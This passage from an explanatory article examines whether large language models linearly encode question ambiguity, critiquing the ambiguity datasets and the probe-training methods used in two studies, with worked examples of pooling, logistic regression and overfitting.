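# Whether large language models encode question ambiguity, and how linear probes detect it

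## Ambiguous questions and what a model computes before it answers

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text one small piece at a time. If a user types only "What's the capital?", the model may answer "Paris", although the question names no country. The model may have no internal signal that the country is missing. Or its internal computation may differ between this question and a complete one, such as "What's the capital of France?", without the difference affecting its reply.

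*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) and *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) report results that favour the second possibility. In both studies, a very simple classifier that uses only numbers from inside the model tells ambiguous questions from clear ones before the model has produced a word. The outward behaviour of models also favours this possibility. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) reports that models often label a question ambiguous when prompted to judge whether it is, but otherwise simply answer it.

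### What makes a question ambiguous

An ambiguous question leaves out something needed to fix a single answer. Often the missing information is a time. The answer to "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?" was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014 (Zhang and Choi, 2021, *SituatedQA*). Other questions in the same dataset lack a place. The answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 for the United States and 1 October 1996 for Nigeria. A question can also leave unclear who or what it refers to. "How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career?" fits two American football players, Clay Matthews Jr. with 69.5 and Clay Matthews III with 91.5 (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020, *AmbigQA*). For *AmbigQA*, people rewrote such questions until only one reading remained, which produced disambiguated questions such as "How many sacks does Clay Matthews III have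 in his career?"

Min and colleagues found that over half of the questions they sampled from Google searches were ambiguous, which makes sense because people searching for something do not yet know what they would have to specify. For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" has two answers, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached ordinary cinemas on 16 November, but a reader has to look this up to notice the ambiguity. A model might therefore pick up on either missing information in the wording, as in "What's the capital?", or a second reading that only knowledge of the world reveals, as in the Harry Potter and Clay Matthews questions.

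The category of ambiguous questions has no precise boundary. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026), which studies software agents on long tasks, separates requests with several valid readings from requests that lack information the task requires. Zhang and colleagues don't make this distinction. Their ambiguous questions are underspecified or lack context, and a person would naturally respond to them by asking for clarification. Whether a question is ambiguous also depends on the context that comes with it. For example, "What's the capital?" is clear after ten minutes of conversation about France.

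Questions are harder to classify when their readings differ but the answer stays the same. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) call this latent ambiguity in *From Answers to Interpretations*. They give the example "What is the tallest building in the world?", where height could be measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, and the same building may be the tallest by both measures. Under the definition above, the question is not ambiguous because its answer is fixed, but a follow-up question could easily expose the difference.

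### Ambiguity, ignorance and questions without an answer

A model can also be uncertain because it lacks knowledge. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and better training could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input and remains however much the model learns. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two questions. A model will be uncertain about "What is 2+3?" only if it has not learned to add. More political knowledge would not settle "Who is the president of this country?", because the user needs to say which country they mean.

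Hou and colleagues quantify aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the true distribution of answers, and Liu and colleagues adopt the same definition:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ is the correct answer to question $x$, and the base-two logarithm gives the result in bits. If half of the people who ask about Clay Matthews mean the father and half mean the son, the entropy is 1 bit. If nine in ten mean the son, it falls to about 0.47 bits, and if the question specifies which one, it is zero. This measure treats ambiguity as a matter of degree, which seems right. "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", another example from Nahum and colleagues, could refer to a Canadian or Australian note, but most people who ask it probably mean the American one.

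Aleatoric uncertainty corresponds to ambiguity less closely than the formula suggests. The request "Name a river in France" is unambiguous but has many correct answers. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) also counts contradictions in the training data, which are unrelated to how a user words a question, as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not hold in conversation. A model can remove the supposedly irreducible uncertainty in an underspecified question by asking what the user meant.

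Liu and colleagues train a classifier to label questions as clear or ambiguous. Their motivating example is "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?", to which the safe answer depends on facts about the patient that the question omits. They describe the classifier as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, but nothing in its training measures how widely the correct answers spread, so it is safer to say that it detects questions labeled "ambiguous".

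Why look inside the model at all, when one could ask the question ten times and see whether the replies agree? Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, supply a formula that shows the difficulty. They split answering into two steps, settling what the question means and then finding the answer to that reading:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q)$$

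The sum runs over the possible readings $d$ of the question $q$. $P(d \mid q)$ represents uncertainty about meaning, and $P(a \mid d)$ represents uncertainty about facts. A model that knows both players' figures and chooses evenly between the two readings replies 69.5 half the time and 91.5 the other half. A worse model that half remembers both figures could give the same even split when asked the disambiguated question about Clay Matthews III. The replies alone therefore cannot show whether a model is uncertain about the meaning or the facts. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to detectors that rely only on repeated sampling in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*.

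The opposite failure also occurs, where the replies agree although the question is ambiguous. Nahum and colleagues point out that a model that knows about only one of the players may give his figure whichever one the user means. Cole and colleagues tried several methods that use a model's output to predict which questions human annotators had marked ambiguous. The best was 58% accurate on a set in which 53% of the questions were ambiguous, only five percentage points better than calling every question ambiguous.

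An unanswerable question is different again because its answer does not exist or is not in the text that comes with the question, however clearly the user asks. Zhang and Choi set such cases aside, giving the example of who was CEO of Google before Google was founded, a question whose meaning is clear. "I can't answer that" is a sensible reply to an unanswerable question, an ambiguous one or one beyond the model's knowledge, and a signal inside the model might also fail to distinguish the three. Studies of unanswerable questions help assess that possibility.

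### Prefilling and hidden states

Before a model generates any part of its reply, it processes the whole prompt in a first pass. This pass is prefilling.

A language model starts from tokens, the words and fragments of words that software splits the text into. "What's the capital?" becomes about five tokens: "What", "'s", "the", "capital" and the question mark. The model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. At this point, the vector for "capital" is the same regardless of the rest of the question.

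The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. As a result, the vector for the question mark carries information about the words before it. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Zhang and colleagues write it as $h_t^{(\ell)}$, where $t$ is the token's position and $\ell$ is the layer.

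The numbers add up quickly. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta that both main studies use, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 coordinates. Five tokens therefore yield 5 × 32 × 4,096 = 655,360 numbers before the reply begins. (The true figure is higher, since a chat model wraps the user's question in some formatting tokens of its own.)

The model starts generating its reply only after the last layer has finished processing the prompt. It converts the final hidden state of the last prompt token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token and adds it to the text. It then computes hidden states for the new token and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

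A signal found during prefilling cannot come from the text of the answer, because the model has not written any of it yet. In models of this type, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so writing the answer later does not change the prompt's hidden states.

Because of the one-way rule, if a model is given "What's the capital?" and "What's the capital of France?" in the same format, its hidden states are identical up to and including the word "capital". The hidden state at "capital" therefore can't show whether the question goes on to name a country. This is one reason to read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, as Liu and colleagues do, because by then the model has processed the entire question.

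The model uses the hidden state of the prompt's last token to select the first token of its reply, so a signal there could reflect the kind of reply the model is about to give, such as a request for clarification. The model also computes its hidden states from the whole prompt, so they can carry information about the question's length or style as well as about what it leaves out.

### What "linearly encoded" means

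A model encodes a property linearly if a weighted sum of the coordinates of its hidden state separates cases with the property from cases without it.

Suppose a model's hidden states have just two coordinates. Three ambiguous questions give the points (2, 1), (4, 3) and (6, 5), and three clear questions give (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). No cut-off on either coordinate alone separates the two groups, because the sorted values alternate between clear and ambiguous questions. But subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives 1 for every ambiguous question and −1 for every clear one. This is a weighted sum with weights 1 and −1, and a cut-off of zero separates the groups. On a graph, the cut-off is a diagonal line between them.

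Information can also be present in a form that no such line captures. For example, if the ambiguous questions are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the clear ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no straight line separates the two groups, but multiplying the coordinates does, giving 1 for ambiguous questions and −1 for clear ones. Saying that a model encodes ambiguity linearly is therefore a stronger claim than saying that the information is present.

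With thousands of coordinates the line becomes a flat boundary in a space nobody can draw, but the arithmetic does not change:

$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

The probe classifies a question as ambiguous if $s$ is positive and clear if $s$ is negative. Both main studies use this form and then convert $s$ to a score between 0 and 1.

Liu and colleagues also plotted the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, for clear and ambiguous versions of medical questions. They projected the hidden states onto the two directions of greatest variation. In several layers, the clear and ambiguous questions formed well-separated clusters. Because the projection does not use the labels, this separation means that the two sets differ along some of the largest variations in the data, though it does not show what the difference is.

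A weighted sum fitted to the labels deserves more suspicion. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to 4,097 points however they are labeled, barring special arrangements of the points. Zhang and colleagues fit theirs on 800 questions. Even if they had assigned the labels at random, a flat boundary would almost certainly separate those 800 perfectly, so only its performance on questions not used in the fitting counts as evidence.

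If the weighted sum sorts new questions correctly, the label can be read out of the hidden states. But the classifier may be detecting something other than ambiguity, such as length. "What's the capital of France?" is longer than "What's the capital?", so a classifier that in effect measured length would get that pair right. A model might also carry a good signal of ambiguity that no later step of its computation uses, in which case it would still answer "Paris" to "What's the capital?"

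## How the ambiguous and clear questions are made

A probe learns whatever differences between its ambiguous and clear training questions help it predict the label. What it measures therefore depends on who wrote each set of questions and how they were labelled. Zhang and colleagues take their questions from two existing collections, AmbigQA and SituatedQA. Liu and colleagues built their own, CV-MedBench, from medical exam questions.

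### AmbigQA: search questions and their rewrites

AmbigQA contains 14,042 questions that people typed into Google. For each one, Min and colleagues paid crowdworkers to search English Wikipedia and list every plausible answer. If a worker found only one answer, they left the wording unchanged, and the question counts as clear. If they found several, they wrote a new version of the question for each answer, changing as few words as possible, so that only that answer fit. A question such as "When does the new family guy season come out?" would have needed a new version for every season, so workers covered at most the three most recent events before 2018.

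AmbigQA labels a question ambiguous if someone found a second answer to it, so the label depends on how thoroughly people looked. One worker handled each training question, nobody checked the result, and 47% of these questions were labeled ambiguous. For the development and test questions, two workers searched independently and a third reviewed their lists where they differed. The ambiguous share was 51% in the development set and 56% in the test set. Min and colleagues think the lone workers missed some answers, although the test questions were also harder. The "clear" questions therefore probably include some ambiguous ones whose second answer nobody found.

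To make a pair, Zhang and colleagues take an ambiguous question from AmbigQA and use its original wording as the ambiguous member and one of its rewrites as the clear member. Their example is "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?", which asks for the most valuable player without naming the sport. The rewrite is "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?" It adds two words to the original eight: "NBA", which specifies the game, and "in", which only corrects the grammar. A classifier could tell the two questions apart by the named league, the length or the grammar, and its score would be the same in each case.

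None of the studies behind these datasets reports the average length of its ambiguous and clear questions. But Min and colleagues sort 100 questions by the source of the ambiguity and give an example of each type, and the word counts of those examples give a rough idea of length. The shares of the types add up to more than 100% because a question can be ambiguous in several ways.

| Source of ambiguity | Share | What the rewrites change in the example | Words in original | Words in rewrites |
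|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 39% | Add "informally" or "legally" to a question about a wedding in a TV series | 11 | 13, 13 |
| Property | 27% | Say whether an episode count includes a special episode | 9 | 16, 15 |
| Person or thing | 23% | Add "Jr." or "III" to a player's name | 10 | 11, 11 |
| Type of answer | 16% | Ask for the group or the lead singer instead of "who" | 10 | 11, 14 |
| Time | 13% | Replace "the new season" with a season number | 9 | 8, 8, 8 |
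| Several questions in one | 3% | Ask about one office holder instead of two | 10 | 8, 8 |

The rewrites are only slightly longer than the original questions, averaging about eleven words compared with just under ten, and in two of the six examples they are shorter. No single phrase marks a question as a rewrite. Workers often added a year, but the hundred most frequent edits make up only 36% of all edits.

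The workers also cleaned up the questions' writing, and this problem is harder to dismiss. They added a plural and a verb to "How many episode in seven deadly sins season 2?" and changed "clay matthews" to "Clay Matthews III". People type searches carelessly, and paid workers tend to correct the mistakes when they rewrite them. Some of the clear questions are therefore better written than their ambiguous versions in ways unrelated to the ambiguity.

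### SituatedQA: answers that depend on time or place

Zhang and Choi gathered questions from several collections and had annotators vote yes, maybe or no on whether the answer depends on when or where someone asks. For time dependence, they could use questions as originally worded. Depending on the split, 28% to 36% were time-dependent.

Place-dependent questions are scarce in such collections because the annotators who built the collections often rejected these questions as ambiguous. Zhang and Choi therefore made their own by using software to delete the place name from questions that had one, along with any preposition before it. If the place was the subject of the sentence, the software replaced it with "we", which produced odd questions like "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities?" Annotators then judged whether the answer to the edited question still depended on the place.

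SituatedQA stores each question with a date or place and the matching answer, rather than with a handwritten rewrite like those in AmbigQA. When Zhang and Choi needed a complete question for their own experiments, they added a stock phrase to the end, such as "as of 2017" or "in Tokyo". Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they made their clear questions this way, but their example fits the pattern: "Who was the president in 1989?" becomes "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" If they did, every clear question is at least two words longer than its partner and ends in one of two formulas, which would be a much more uniform cue than anything in AmbigQA.

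The example is also flawed because Russia had no president in 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev became president of the Soviet Union in 1990, and Boris Yeltsin became president of Russia in 1991. The rewritten question is clear but unanswerable, so a question counts as "clear" in these data if it states its context, even if it has no answer.

Zhang and Choi would not call all their context-dependent questions ambiguous. They point out that people usually take a question to be about the present time and place, so a question with one answer in that context may not strike anyone as ambiguous. They recommend treating missing context separately from ambiguity of meaning, but Zhang and colleagues merge the two. For example, Zhang and colleagues list "Who is the current prime minister of iraq?" as ambiguous. The answer changes over the years, so the question is time-dependent, but it names the country and,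 with "current", the time. Few people would respond by asking what the user meant, which is the response that Zhang and colleagues say identifies an ambiguous question.

### CV-MedBench: exam questions made vague

CV-MedBench instead starts with clear questions and makes them ambiguous. Liu and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from three public datasets (MedQA, MedMCQA and MedExQA) and instructed a language model to rewrite each one as an ordinary user might ask it. They mention OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example of a suitable model.

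The instructions describe three ways to make a question ambiguous. The model can omit context, so that a 60-year-old diabetic man with a foot ulcer, fever and chills becomes "A man with an infected wound on his foot feels unwell." It can replace precise terms with vaguer ones, so that methotrexate, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, becomes "a new medication for joint pain". It can also introduce a mild contradiction, as in the example of a newborn who "appears healthy" but has a very high level of bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, "that is probably not serious".

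The model selects one or more of these methods for each question. Liu and colleagues do not report how often it used each one. The frequencies matter because a contradiction by itself leaves nothing out, so a question containing one may confuse a reader without being ambiguous in the way "What's the capital?" is. The model is also instructed to return a question unchanged if no method suits it. Any such question would appear in both classes with identical wording, and Liu and colleagues do not report how many there were.

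The training set has 1,600 questions, half from MedQA and half from MedMCQA. The test set has 5,029 questions, with 1,273 from MedQA, 2,816 from MedMCQA and 940 from MedExQA, which covers less common specialties such as occupational therapy. Each question has a clear version and an ambiguous version.

The example pair in Liu and colleagues' paper differs in much more than ambiguity, although they write that the two versions "differ only in ambiguity level". The 95-word clear version describes a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and feels burning when she urinates. It gives her age, temperature, blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate and oxygen level, then the findings of a physical examination. The 37-word ambiguous version begins "A pregnant woman feels pain while urinating" and ends "What is the best way to help her?"

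Some of the removed details affect the answer. The stage of pregnancy affects which antibiotics are safe, and a normal temperature with no tenderness near the kidneys makes a kidney infection unlikely. The rewrite also drops the cranberry extract she had been taking, which matters much less. The style is different too. The clear version is full of numbers and clinical terms like "costovertebral angle tenderness", while the ambiguous version is conversational and has no numbers. One pair is not enough to estimate an average, but instructions to remove detail will shorten most questions, and exam questions about patients have a lot of detail to remove.

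### Questions that were clear from the start

Both collections that Zhang and colleagues use include many questions that were clear as originally asked. Su and Cardie's random sample of 1,000 AmbigQA questions contained 425 clear questions and 575 ambiguous ones, which came with 2,460 rewrites. In SituatedQA, roughly two thirds of the questions that annotators checked for time dependence do not depend on time.

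Zhang and colleagues' pairs contain none of these questions. In their AmbigQA data, every ambiguous question keeps the original search wording and every clear question is an edited version, so a probe could score well just by detecting edits. CV-MedBench has the opposite problem, since its clear questions are the originals and its ambiguous questions are rewrites. A classifier that recognized edited text would be right on one dataset and wrong on the other, but one that recognized short or unspecific text could be right on both.

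Pairs are useful because their two questions share a topic, so a probe cannot succeed by learning, for example, that sports questions tend to be ambiguous. Questions in their original wording lack this control. Zhang and Choi found that annotators judged 41.6% of questions time-dependent when the answer came from a Wikipedia table, but only 11.1% when it came from a paragraph. A probe trained on such questions could learn to recognize the kind of question that a table answers instead of ambiguity.

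Telling ambiguous questions from questions that were clear as first asked looks much harder, at least in AmbigQA. Min and colleagues trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to do this from the question alone. It was 67% accurate, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common label. Time dependence is easier to detect. A version of BERT that Zhang and Choi trained was 93.8% accurate on their test questions, compared with 72% for always answering "no". Perhaps words like "most" and "current" help identify time-dependent questions, whereas the wording of a question about Clay Matthews doesn't show that two players share the name. A larger model may have learned about both players, so BERT's poor result on AmbigQA does not establish what a larger model's hidden states contain.

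Larger models also do poorly on these clear questions when asked directly whether a question is ambiguous. Most of the ten models that Su and Cardie tested recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions but did noticeably worse on the clear ones, often calling them ambiguous. The pairs therefore leave out the group that models judge least accurately.

Zhang and colleagues test their already trained classifiers on 1,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA, the only questions they use that were clear as first asked. Quiz writers try to ensure that only one answer fits, so these questions are probably more like the careful rewrites than like ordinary searches.

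SituatedQA allows a closer comparison because Zhang and Choi also attached dates to questions whose answers do not change over time. These questions are clear with or without the date, so a probe that tracks ambiguity should give both versions about the same score.

### How far people agree on the labels

For AmbigQA, Min and colleagues compared two workers' answer lists using an F1 score, which is 100 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The average score was 60.8. If one worker lists a single answer and the other lists that answer plus a second, the score is about 67, even though they disagree about whether the question is ambiguous. Agreement was higher at the review stage. Reviewers changed something in 24% of the questions, and when members of the research team redid 50 of the reviews, their lists matched the reviewers' with a score of 89.0. These scores measure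 agreement on answers, and Min and colleagues do not report how often two workers would agree on whether a question is ambiguous.

Zhang and Choi measure agreement on the label itself with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.62 for time and 0.56 for place. If a third of all votes were "yes" and the rest "no", two annotators voting at random in those proportions would agree 56% of the time, and a kappa of 0.6 would correspond to agreement about 82% of the time. Some disagreements were reasonable. For example, annotators split on "when were electric trains introduced", which could be about the world or about one country.

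Zhang and Choi discarded questions on which the votes split or most annotators said "maybe", which made up 11% of the data. They describe these questions as usually highly ambiguous, such as "What are the measurements of a vintage oil can?" The dataset that Zhang and colleagues use to study ambiguity therefore lacks some of the most ambiguous questions, along with the borderline cases that would be hardest for a probe.

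For CV-MedBench, two judges each compared 200 rewritten questions with their originals and marked whether the rewrite kept the medical topic, was ambiguous and read fluently. Each judge passed 192 of the 200 (96%) on ambiguity. This is a pass rate, although Liu and colleagues call it an agreement rate. The judges could have agreed on anywhere from 184 to all 200 questions, depending on how many of their eight rejections overlapped. The low end, 92%, is about what chance would produce when both judges pass 96% of the questions. The judges could also see what was missing from each rewrite because they had the original beside it, whereas a reader with only the rewrite might find it answerable. Nobody assessed whether the original questions were clear, so the check covers only half of the labels.

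### What a yes-or-no label loses

Nearly every question leaves something unsaid, but some leave out far more than others. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces VagueBench, a dataset that records how much is missing. The researchers started with 4,930 complete requests to a commercial AI assistant and identified what the user wanted done and which details they had specified, an average of 4.63 details per request. They then wrote two vaguer versions of each request. For example, given a request to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications, they first removed the word "summarize" but kept the details, then cut the request to "Help me work on this article". Because they removed the information themselves, they know how much is missing from each version and can tell apart two versions that a yes-or-no label would put in the same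 class.

The label also covers both plainly incomplete questions and questions whose second reading takes knowledge to notice. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates the two. The natural response to a plainly incomplete question is to ask for more information, but a useful response to a question about Clay Matthews names the two players and asks which one is meant. A probe trained on both kinds under one label might detect only the plainly incomplete questions and still score well if the data contain enough of them.

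Liu and colleagues train on labels of 0 and 1, although the entropy measure they adopt allows for degrees of ambiguity. They argue that people rate degrees inconsistently and agree more on yes-or-no labels. That is plausible, but their human check can't test it because it collected only yes-or-no judgments. VagueBench suggests avoiding the problem by counting missing details instead of asking people for a rating. For VagueBench, human and language-model annotations of intentions and details agreed with a kappa of at least 0.81.

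Liu and colleagues also argue that the probe recovers degrees of ambiguity by itself, because its output can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. But an output of 0.6 might mean that a question is slightly ambiguous, or only that it resembles both groups. In their case study, a user asks how to treat an itchy rash, and the probe gives the question 0.82. The user then explains that the rash appeared after they tried a scented lotion and that they have no fever, and the score falls to 0.39. Because this is below the cut-off of 0.5, the system treats the question as clear and answers it, even though the user has not given their age or current medications, which the system had requested.

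## How a linear probe is trained on a model's activations

The score of 0.82 for the itchy rash is a weighted sum of a hidden state's coordinates, converted to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers find the weights by training a small classifier on labeled questions. The language model stays frozen throughout, which means that its own parameters don't change. Both main studies follow the same basic procedure:

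1. Run each question through the frozen model, stopping before it generates a reply.
2. Store the hidden states after one layer, $\ell$. There is one vector for each token of the prompt.
3. Reduce these vectors to a single vector, $z$, by averaging them or by keeping only the last.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the training questions. This is a search for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that predict the labels from $z$.
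5. Fix $w$ and $b$, and test the probe on questions that had no part in the fitting.

Collecting the activations takes most of the computation. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a related probe to predict whether a model will answer a trivia question correctly. They used about 160 hours of GPU time, mostly to collect activations, but fitting the probe to 10,000 of them took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

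### From hidden states to a probability

Zhang and colleagues reduce the hidden states to one vector by mean pooling. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, they compute

$$z = \bar{h}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^{(\ell)}$$

Suppose a model's hidden states have only three coordinates, and those for "What's the capital?" are (1, 0, 2) for "What", (0, 1, 1) for "'s", (1, 0, 0) for "the", (2, −1, 1) for "capital" and (1, 2, 0) for the question mark. The five vectors add up to (5, 2, 4), and dividing by five gives $z$ = (1, 0.4, 0.8).

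The probe then computes the probability that the question is ambiguous:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into 0.5. If the weights are (1.5, 2, −1) and $b$ is −0.5, the weighted sum is 1.5 × 1 + 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1. The sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, so the probe gives the question a 73% probability of being ambiguous.

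To find good weights, both studies minimize a penalty for wrong predictions called binary cross-entropy. With $u = 1$ for an ambiguous question and $u = 0$ for a clear one, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -u\ln p - (1-u)\ln(1-p)$$

The loss for "What's the capital?" is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the label were "clear", the loss for the same prediction would be 1.31. Subtracting a multiple of $(p-u)z$ from the weights and the same multiple of $(p-u)$ from $b$ reduces the loss fastest. Here $p-u$ is −0.27, so using a multiple of 1 raises the weights by (0.27, 0.11, 0.22) and $b$ by 0.27, and the predicted probability rises from 0.73 to 0.85. Other questions change the weights in other directions, and fitting continues until the average loss over all the training questions stops falling.

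### Averaging the tokens or keeping the last one

Zhang and colleagues average over every token at layer 14, while Liu and colleagues keep only the hidden state of the final prompt token.

Averaging the vectors and then applying the weights gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) writes the mean-pooled probe the second way. In the example, the five tokens score −1, 0.5, 1, −0.5 and 5, which average to 1, with nearly all the evidence coming from the question mark. If the prompt had 45 more tokens that each scored zero, the average would fall to 0.1 and the probability to 0.52. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes how mean pooling dilutes signals that only a few tokens carry. This could matter for a question like the one about Clay Matthews, where the tokens before the name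 cannot carry any sign that two players share it.

Averaging the hidden states across tokens can preserve information that the last token has lost. For example, a token in the middle of a question might reflect an unclear pronoun more strongly than the last token does. Each hidden state compresses the text before it, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that averaging can recover a signal that no single position retains.

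Mean pooling also picks up prompt length, regardless of how the model processes the question. The first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state is the same in every prompt that starts with that token. Suppose one coordinate is 100 at the first token and zero everywhere else. Its average is 20 over the five tokens of "What's the capital?" and about 14 over the seven tokens of "What's the capital of France?", so a probe could separate the two questions by length using that coordinate alone. Any fixed formatting before the question adds to the effect, because its share of the average also shrinks as the question gets longer.

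Using the final token avoids this arithmetic, although the model may still represent length there in some other way. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, uses the final token to predict whether a model will refuse a question or make up an answer. He points out that the token's hidden state at the last layer is only one linear step from the scores for the first word of the reply. Liu and colleagues selected the last of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's 32 layers, so their probe could be detecting the opening words of the reply rather than a property of the question.

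A probe that reads a single position is also more sensitive to incidental formatting. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) warns that final-token readings are sensitive to closing punctuation. If most of the clear questions ended in a question mark and most of the ambiguous ones did not, a final-token probe could score well by detecting the punctuation. Ending every prompt with the same formatting token helps, but attention can still carry information about the earlier punctuation into that token's hidden state.

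The better choice seems to depend on the task. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* got better results from averages when it used activations to change a model's language. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* found the last token best for detecting environmental content, but max pooling, which takes each coordinate's largest value across the tokens, best for social and governance content. A probe can also learn how much weight to give each token, as one does in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), but this means fitting even more parameters. Neither main study on ambiguity reports trying the other's method, so a difference between their scores could come from the pooling, the questions or both.

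### Logistic regression and the difference between class means

A simpler way to get the weights is to average the vectors of the ambiguous questions, average those of the clear questions and subtract one from the other. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues build their probe this way. With labels for ambiguity in place of theirs, the formulas are

$$w = \mu_{\text{amb}} - \mu_{\text{clr}}, \qquad \text{score}(z) = \frac{(z-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

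where $\mu$ is the point halfway between the two means. A positive score puts a question on the ambiguous side. The score is not a probability, but *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) gets one by keeping $w$ and fitting only $b$ with logistic regression.

The two methods can agree or differ sharply. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the ambiguous questions were at (2, 1), (4, 3) and (6, 5), and the clear ones at (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). The class means are (4, 3) and (3, 4), and their difference is (1, −1), the same weights that separated the groups. If the ambiguous question at (6, 5) moves to (12, 11), subtracting the second coordinate from the first still gives 1 for every ambiguous question and −1 for every clear one, so a logistic regression can separate them perfectly. But the ambiguous mean moves to (6, 5), the difference between the means becomes (3, 1),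 and a boundary halfway between the means misclassifies three of the six questions.

The difference between means fails here because it ignores how the points spread around each mean. The points lie along a diagonal, and one distant point shifts the mean along it. Kazei found a similar pattern in a real model, Qwen3-1.7B. The direction between the average "refusal" and the average "wrong answer" was 63 degrees from the direction his trained probe used.

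The simpler method fits no weights beyond the averages, so it is less able to exploit chance patterns in the training questions. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, found it about as accurate as logistic regression at telling true statements from false ones, and the directions it found had more influence on the model's output. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) runs both methods at the same layer to test whether a signal depends on how the probe is fitted. Neither main study reports this comparison for ambiguity, though a good score from the class means would show that the result does not depend on tuning thousands of weights.

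### Why accuracy on the training questions proves nothing

A flat boundary can almost always separate Zhang and colleagues' 800 training questions, whatever their labels, because the probe has far more weights than there are questions. It has 3,072 weights for Gemma 7B and 4,096 for each of the other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

A probe classifies all 800 questions correctly if its weights $w$ and bias $b$ make $w \cdot z + b$ equal 1 for every ambiguous question and −1 for every clear one. For Llama, this gives 800 equations with 4,097 unknowns, which have infinitely many solutions unless some of the vectors are exact combinations of others.

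Kazei had 784 questions and activation vectors with 2,048 coordinates each. He expected an ordinary logistic regression to overfit badly, meaning it would fit quirks of the training questions that don't recur in new ones, so he first compressed each vector to the 16 directions of greatest variation. A probe with more weights than training questions can still work on new questions, and Zhang and colleagues' probes are over 90% accurate on test sets of 2,000 questions. If the questions are independent, that is enough to measure an accuracy of 90% to within about 1.3 percentage points.

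Separable data also cause a problem for fitting. Once a set of weights classifies every training question correctly, doubling the weights and $b$ always lowers the loss. In the worked example, doubling them changes the weighted sum from 1 to 2 and the loss from 0.31 to 0.13. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the weights keep growing until the software stops. The predicted probabilities move towards 0 and 1, so they can be far more extreme than they should be.

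The usual remedy is regularization, which adds a cost for large weights:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_i + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights smaller and makes the probe less able to fit the peculiarities of individual questions. Neither main study mentions such a penalty. Zhang and colleagues may still have used one, because scikit-learn, a common library for logistic regression, applies one by default.

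When training penalizes large weights, the scale of each coordinate matters. A coordinate whose values are a hundred times larger than another's needs a weight only a hundredth as large to have the same effect, so the penalty barely affects it. Kazei avoids this by rescaling every coordinate to the same spread, using only the training questions to work out the scale. Zhang and colleagues don't report any rescaling. They rank coordinates by the size of their weights, and without rescaling, that ranking also depends on each coordinate's scale.

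### Choosing a layer and splitting the questions

A 32-layer model can have a probe at each layer, and picking the one with the best test score makes the result look better than it is. If every probe were no better than chance, each would score 50% on a 100-question test, give or take about 5 percentage points. The best of the 32 would average about 60% if their scores were independent. Neighboring layers have similar hidden states, so the actual inflation is smaller, and a larger test set reduces it further. Kazei takes the best of 29 layers and therefore warns readers not to trust advantages of only a couple of points.

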